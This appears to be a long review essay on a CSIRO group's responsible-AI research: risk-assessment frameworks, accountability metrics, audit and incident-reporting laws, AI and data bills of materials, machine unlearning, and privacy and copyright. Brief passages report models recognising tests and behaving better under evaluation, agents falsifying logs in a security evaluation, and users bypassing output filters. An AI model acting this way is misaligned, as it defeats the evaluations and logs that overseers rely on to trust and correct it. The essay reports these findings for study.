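Evaluating agents in real use has become more important since the paper appeared. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results before release are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

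A drawback of continuous adjustment is that an agent that changes at run time is no longer exactly the one that passed the offline tests. Xing's point about testing only one version of a model applies even more here, since that version may soon change. A team using the process would need rules on which changes can take effect immediately and which need new tests first.

### Sixteen ways to assess risk

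Tests show what a system did in particular cases, but people still have to decide which harms matter and whether the safeguards are adequate. Governments and companies have published questionnaires and guides to help with those decisions. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compare 16 such frameworks, collected in November 2022. Xing is the fifth of seven authors. Government agencies published nine of the frameworks, and the others include a Microsoft template and a toolkit for AI that children use.

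Only five frameworks specify mitigations, or steps to reduce a risk. Seven others mention mitigations without setting them out clearly, and four do not cover them. An organisation using one of those four could learn that its system may discriminate but get no advice on how to reduce that risk.

Only two frameworks cover the risks that remain after a mitigation or that the mitigation creates, and both do so briefly. The framework from the Australian state of New South Wales includes the question "Are there any residual risks?" The privacy problem with the clinic's recorder is an example of a risk that a mitigation created.

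The 13 frameworks with a step-by-step procedure all use questionnaires or checklists and rely heavily on the assessors' own answers. Canada's online tool calculates scores automatically, but it cannot correct wrong or overly generous answers. Xia and colleagues therefore call for objective tools and techniques to supplement the assessors' judgement.

Xing and his colleagues want frameworks to be concrete and connected. A concrete framework tells its users what to do, what inputs they need and who should help. How concrete it is depends on the reader, since a question that seems specific to a manager may be useless to a developer. A framework that only names bias as a risk and lists its sources is not concrete. In a connected framework, practical techniques support each high-level demand, and the parts fit together across teams and stages of development. For example, the framework would link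 a board's rule that "the agent must protect privacy" to a specific guardrail and a test of that guardrail, and the board would receive the test result.

The sample limits these findings. Xia and colleagues excluded academic papers because they wanted frameworks in practical use, and they found that the papers either discussed those frameworks or gave too little detail. The study therefore cannot show how academic methods compare, including those that adapt failure analysis from engineering. It also reflects the state of the field in late 2022, and its entry for NIST refers to a draft. One author scored how concrete each source was and two others reviewed the scores, so the selection involved some of the subjective judgement that Xia and colleagues criticise.

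### The accountability metrics

A risk assessment looks for possible harm, but accountability also requires someone to answer for the system and put things right after harm occurs. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023, with Xing as the last of six authors) reviews 40 academic and 24 other sources to find practices that an organisation could check. It divides accountability into responsibility (who answers for what), auditability (whether evidence exists to judge their actions) and redressability (whether people can obtain a remedy).

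The catalogue's eleven process metrics cover what an organisation should do. Resource metrics cover the laws, guidelines and tools that help it do so, and product metrics cover the resulting documents or system features.

| Part | Process metrics | Resources | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Roles; governance committee; risk tolerance; training; assessment of staff and organisational competence | Laws, standards, guidelines | Contracts, policies, certificates, assessment reports |
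| Auditability | Records of data; records of models; system records and logs; audits | Laws, audit guidelines, documentation tools | Provenance records, audit reports, compliance certificates |
| Redressability | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy | Incident management tools, design case studies | Incident records, feedback functions, backup components |

Most of these are metrics only in a loose sense, because they are usually answered yes or no. Applying three of them to the clinic's agent shows how much such an answer can leave out.

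On roles and responsibilities, the clinic answers yes because the practice manager is in charge of the agent. This is useful because a patient's complaint will reach a particular person. But the answer does not show whether the manager knows how to switch the agent off, or whether the contract makes the model's supplier responsible for anything.

**System records and logs.** The clinic answers yes again, because software stores every request and reply. It would give the same answer if the log omitted the agent's calls to the calendar, if nobody read the log, or if the agent had falsified it, as some agents learned to do in the OpenAI security evaluation.

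**Incident reporting and response.** The answer is yes, because the clinic's website has a complaints form. But Maria Rossi may not know that software moved her appointment, and would then have no reason to report it as an AI incident. The answer also doesn't cover how long the clinic takes to reply or whether it changes the agent afterwards.

The catalogue lists finer points under each metric, such as whether reporting channels are easy to see and whether an organisation ranks incidents by severity, but a yes-or-no answer does not record them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and plan better scoring. They were still validating the metrics with users when they published. The C2AIRA study, which shares five authors with the catalogue, criticises self-assessment, and that criticism applies here too unless an outsider checks the answers. A clinic with good paperwork could score eleven out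 of eleven even if its agent were careless.

### Audits and incident reports in law

Two American states now require some large developers to do part of what the catalogue recommends. The idea did not originate with the catalogue, which notes that audits were already becoming a regulatory requirement in 2023, with Singapore, the European Union and Canada among its examples.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The catalogue's audit metric is broader, calling for both internal and external audits before deployment, after deployment and after an incident. A yearly audit could come many months after the change that caused a problem.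 However, the catalogue is voluntary, while SB 315 is binding on the developers it covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. The catalogue sets no deadline or penalty. Its incident metric is meant to help an organisation improve its system by opening channels such as online forms and hotlines to all stakeholders and investigating what they report. The law puts the duty to report on the developer, who may not hear about harm in a product that another company has built on its model.

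The clinic is far below New York's revenue threshold. If its agent gave one patient's details to another, health privacy law might apply, but the RAISE Act would not require the clinic to report anything. The company that supplied the model might have to report a critical incident, but only if it learned of one.

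## Tracing components and data: bills of materials, deletion and copyright

If a model inside a clinic's agent leaks a patient's details, the company that made the model may never hear of it unless someone can tell that the agent used its model. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product, so people can trace a faulty component to the products that contain it. Xing and his colleagues first studied how well this works for ordinary software, then proposed similar records for models and datasets.

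### What SBOM users report

For *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023), Xia, Bi, Xing and two co-authors interviewed 17 people from 13 organisations who worked with software bills of materials (SBOMs). They drew 26 statements from the interviews and put them to a wider group in an online survey. They received 129 responses and kept 65, from 15 countries, after removing incomplete or hurried answers and those from people who did not know what an SBOM was.

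They do not report what share of their own respondents used SBOMs. They cite a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, in which 47% produced or used them, but their own results are less encouraging. In their survey, 83.1% agreed that third-party components come without SBOMs, and 87.7% agreed that organisations do not generate them for all their software. The main obstacles were these:

| Obstacle | Agree | Disagree |
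|---|---|---|
| Organisations hesitate to adopt SBOMs | 80.0% | 7.7% |
| Few tools exist for using an SBOM once it arrives | 75.4% | 12.3% |
| Tools are not standardised and do not work well together | 73.8% | 10.8% |
| Users cannot check that a generated SBOM is accurate and complete | 69.2% | 18.5% |
| Tools can be hard to use | 64.6% | 18.5% |
| Attackers can exploit the information | 63.1% | 20.0% |
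| Producers do not always issue a new SBOM after a change | 53.8% | 35.4% |

Even so, 86.2% thought the benefits outweighed the costs. They already knew about SBOMs, so developers in general may be less keen. In a separate study, *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), only 84 of 150 survey responses indicated familiarity with SBOMs.

Only 47.7% of respondents agreed that SBOMs for AI software differ from ordinary ones, and some interviewees thought a few extra package names would be enough. Xia and colleagues disagree, because an AI system's data, code, model and configuration all change, and an investigator needs to know which versions ran together. They suggest keeping those version records in separate registries, so that a team doesn't have to reissue the whole SBOM whenever it retrains a model.

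### From SBOM to AIBOM

*Trust in Software Supply Chains* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, with Xing as fifth of six authors) proposes that an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) should add a list of the models and the data used to train and test them. It can also record restrictions on use, such as a ban on military applications, and known risks or quality problems. For a model that keeps learning after release, a series of AIBOMs would record each stage.

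Suppliers may not want to publish all this. In the earlier survey, 60% said that vendors of proprietary software should be able to share partial SBOMs. Xia and colleagues therefore use verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements. Anyone can check who signed a credential and whether it has been changed since. The credential contains only either a link to the SBOM or a hash of it, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.

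To disclose part of a list, the supplier hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, represents the whole list. The supplier can then give the buyer one entry and the few hashes needed to recompute the root, so the buyer can confirm that the entry belongs to the signed list without seeing the others. Ten hashes are enough for a list of 1,024 entries (log₂ 1,024 = 10). The supplier should add random data to each entry before hashing it, or a buyer could guess common component names and test the guesses against the hashes.

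Xia and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a supplier prove a single fact, such as that a vulnerable version is not on its list, without disclosing anything else. But the proof would cover only the list, so it would still succeed if the supplier forgot to include the component.

The blockchain, a ledger that several organisations share, stores the identities, credentials, revocations and penalties, while the detailed lists stay on the suppliers' own servers. No single supplier can quietly rewrite the ledger's history. The design also needs an oversight authority to admit suppliers and punish false credentials. If everyone already trusts that authority, it could publish a signed register, so the blockchain may add fairly little.

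### One model on its way to the clinic

Suppose the maker of the clinic's agent buys its model from another company. With the AIBOM design, the records would travel like this:

1. The oversight authority checks the model company's security practices and gives it a credential that allows it to issue others.
2. The model company lists the model's version, training data, restrictions and known weaknesses. It keeps the list, signs a credential linked to it and registers the credential on the blockchain.
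3. The agent's maker checks that credential and includes it in a credential for the whole agent. If it has modified the model, it has to issue a new credential for the modified version.
4. The clinic checks the maker's credentials and asks for the entries it needs, such as the model's version and restrictions.
5. When the model changes, the suppliers issue new lists and credentials. They can revoke the old ones or keep them as a history.

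Each buyer checks only the supplier directly before it, so the clinic relies on the agent's maker to have checked the model company.

Xia and colleagues built only a small part of this, a prototype that shares ordinary SBOMs on a local test blockchain and uses the tree of hashes for selective disclosure. Transactions took an average of 13.7 seconds to confirm on a simulated network that added a block every 12 seconds. The AIBOM remained a proposal, and they report no tests of the zero-knowledge proofs.

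### Official guidance in 2026

Governments have since taken up the idea. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision in June 2025 and a list of minimum elements in May 2026.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts the elements into seven clusters: the document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance indicators. The entries for each model include a hash of the weights, known limitations and any earlier model it derives from. The system entries cover the outside services the system calls and the flow of data between its components. The list closely resembles the 2023 proposal, which also has a field for weaknesses. The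 G7 list includes an ordinary digital signature, which reveals tampering without a blockchain.

The G7 elements are voluntary and supplement a normal SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what a normal SBOM should contain for all software, including AI. CISA published it in July with 17 partner organisations, including Australia's cyber security centre, and it also creates no new legal duty.

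The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027 (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*). The two main SBOM file formats have kept developing, and *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) gives SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.7 as examples of current versions.

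### A list of components is not a safety test

The main objection to all these records is that they show where a component came from but not whether the system is safe. A complete AIBOM for the gym assistant would have named OpenClaw and the version of Claude. If it included the G7 elements, it might also have named the gym's booking interface, but those elements would not have shown that the interface let callers cancel other people's reservations.

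The list may also be wrong. One of the SBOM interviewees described a release engineer who changes the list at the last minute because the customer would otherwise refuse the product. A signature added afterwards would still be valid. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) makes the same point about two existing signing tools, which can show that nobody has altered an SBOM but not that it matches the software.

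The official bodies accept much of this. CISA writes that SBOMs "will not resolve all software security and supply chain concerns". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 document says an AI SBOM is "not sufficient" on its own and should be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Xing's group comes closest to an answer with the AIBOM's field for risks and quality problems, which would put some safety information next to the information on origin. Xia and colleagues also argue that a lasting record would help courts and regulators decide who is liable after harm. The liability argument is stronger, since an investigator has to know which model was running before asking why it failed. The risk field relies on the supplier's own assessment, a problem the group criticised in other risk frameworks. It would be more useful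 if it linked to an outside evaluator's test of the same version.

### Data bills of materials

CSIRO lists Xing as leader of a project on data bills of materials, or DataBOMs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain*, with Xing as sixth of seven authors, set out the minimum that such a record should contain:

- **Where the data came from:** identifiers for the dataset, its versions and the datasets it depends on.
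- **What people may do with it:** the licence.
- **How to reproduce it:** the operations that turned one version into the next.
- **Who is answerable:** an identity for each person or organisation that changed it.

In the case study, a researcher first checks the DataBOM to see whether the institute has already bought a dataset. If so, the researcher uses it, trims or combines it, and records the result as a new version. Later an outsider notices that some missing values appear as zeros. The institute can use the history to find the step where this happened, then warn the original supplier and publish a corrected version with an explanation.

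The data stay with their owners, and the blockchain holds only their descriptions and file paths. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) also favours references to datasets over copies of the raw data, which may be sensitive.

Liu and colleagues built a prototype and measured its speed on a local test blockchain. It retrieved about 27 records a second, while its rate of creating them fell from 6.5 a second to one. That is plenty for a research institute, but at one record a second, a developer who scraped a million websites and wanted a record for each would need almost 12 days.

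### Deleting a person from a model

A DataBOM can help a developer find a person's records, but deleting them from the dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on them. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem. Xing is the fifth of its seven authors.

The right to be forgotten dates from a 2014 ruling against Google by the EU's Court of Justice, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later included it as a right to erasure. It has exceptions, for example where it conflicts with freedom of expression. Zhang and colleagues argue that the right also applies to companies that train language models, because they collect personal data from the web and make it easier to find, much as search engines do.

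A search engine can comply by letting an entry expire when the original page disappears, or by removing the link from its results if the page stays online. A language model has no such entry to remove, because training spreads what it learns across its weights. People also cannot find out everything a model holds about them by questioning it.

False statements are even harder to delete. On 1 April 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same questions about a deceased chemistry professor in two conversations and got two different answers, both inaccurate. A company cannot delete the source of an invented claim, because the claim may not appear anywhere in the training data.

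They weigh several remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Train the model again without the data | Can take months, while the usual deadline is one month |
| Exact unlearning | Divide the data in advance and retrain only the affected part | Can make the model less fair |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjust the weights to imitate the removal | Can remove too much and damage the model |
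| Model editing | Keep the model and store corrections separately | Related facts may stay as they were |
| Filters and instructions | Stop the system from giving the information | Users may get round them, and the data stay in the model |

SISA, the best-known form of exact unlearning, trains a separate model on each part of the data and combines their predictions by voting. With 20 parts, a single deletion request requires retraining only one model. But if 60 requests fall at random across the parts, about 95% of the models will need retraining (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95), which is almost as much work as retraining them all. Google handled more than 3.2 million delisting requests in five years, so a popular model could easily receive 60 deletion requests.

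Zhang and colleagues tested the last remedy in the table. ChatGPT readily described a well-known scandal involving two people. When the prompt included an approved request to remove information about their relationship, ChatGPT declined to answer, citing the request. This shows that a model can follow such an instruction, but the user could still learn from the refusal that there was a relationship somebody wanted forgotten.

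A developer can also act earlier by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the resulting model. The evidence Zhang and colleagues cite for it comes mostly from small models built for specific tasks.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion two years later. It argues that the GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data inside a language model, and notes that the energy for one training run can cost several million dollars. It also considers unlearning far from ready for use, because developers would have to redesign the whole training process to apply it. This is a legal argument, not a regulator's ruling, but if it is right, companies have a duty they have no practical way to meet yet.

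### Privacy and copyright from collection to reuse

Deletion is one of seven problems that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, trace through the life of a dataset. Xing is sixth of nine authors. They use eight stages:

| Stage | Problem |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | The purpose affects whether a developer needs consent or a licence at all |
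| Collection | Owners are hard to reach and often do not know that anyone has taken their data |
| Cleaning | The discussion ties no particular problem to this stage |
| Annotation | Neglect of privacy and copyright here makes later attribution harder |
| Training | The model absorbs the data, which makes withdrawal difficult |
| Evaluation | Removing data may harm performance or fairness in ways that are hard to predict |
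| Deployment | Outputs may expose personal data or resemble protected works |
| Distribution | Outputs may become training data for other models |

The gap at the cleaning stage is odd, because developers could remove names and addresses then, before training a model on the data.

Zhang and colleagues think single fixes fail because each acts at one stage, while the problem spans several. Suppose an illustrator sees an image that closely resembles her work and wants it out of the model. The developer must find out whether her pictures were in the training data before it can make the model unlearn them, and unlearning may make the model worse at other things. An output filter would be quicker, but users have bypassed such filters with simple tricks. Neither measure affects a model that another company has already trained on the first model's images.

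They call for research on consent that stays with the data, on forgetting and its side effects, and on guardrails at every stage. They also want AIBOMs to include encrypted consent records and the licences of copyrighted works. They did not build or test any of this. The group had earlier proposed tags that people attach to what they post online, but these work only when the owner does the posting.

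*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) argues that techniques such as differential privacy are a poor test of copyright infringement because privacy and copyright law have different aims. Privacy techniques are designed to hide whether a particular record was in the data, while copyright law encourages people to use and build on earlier works, as long as they do not copy protected expression without permission. A model could therefore draw heavily on the ideas in one book and fail a privacy test without infringing copyright.

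The two can also conflict over a single item, as when a photographer licenses a portrait for training but the person in it objects. An AIBOM would need to record the licence and the consent separately, so that a developer could see that the portrait was licensed but its subject had not consented.
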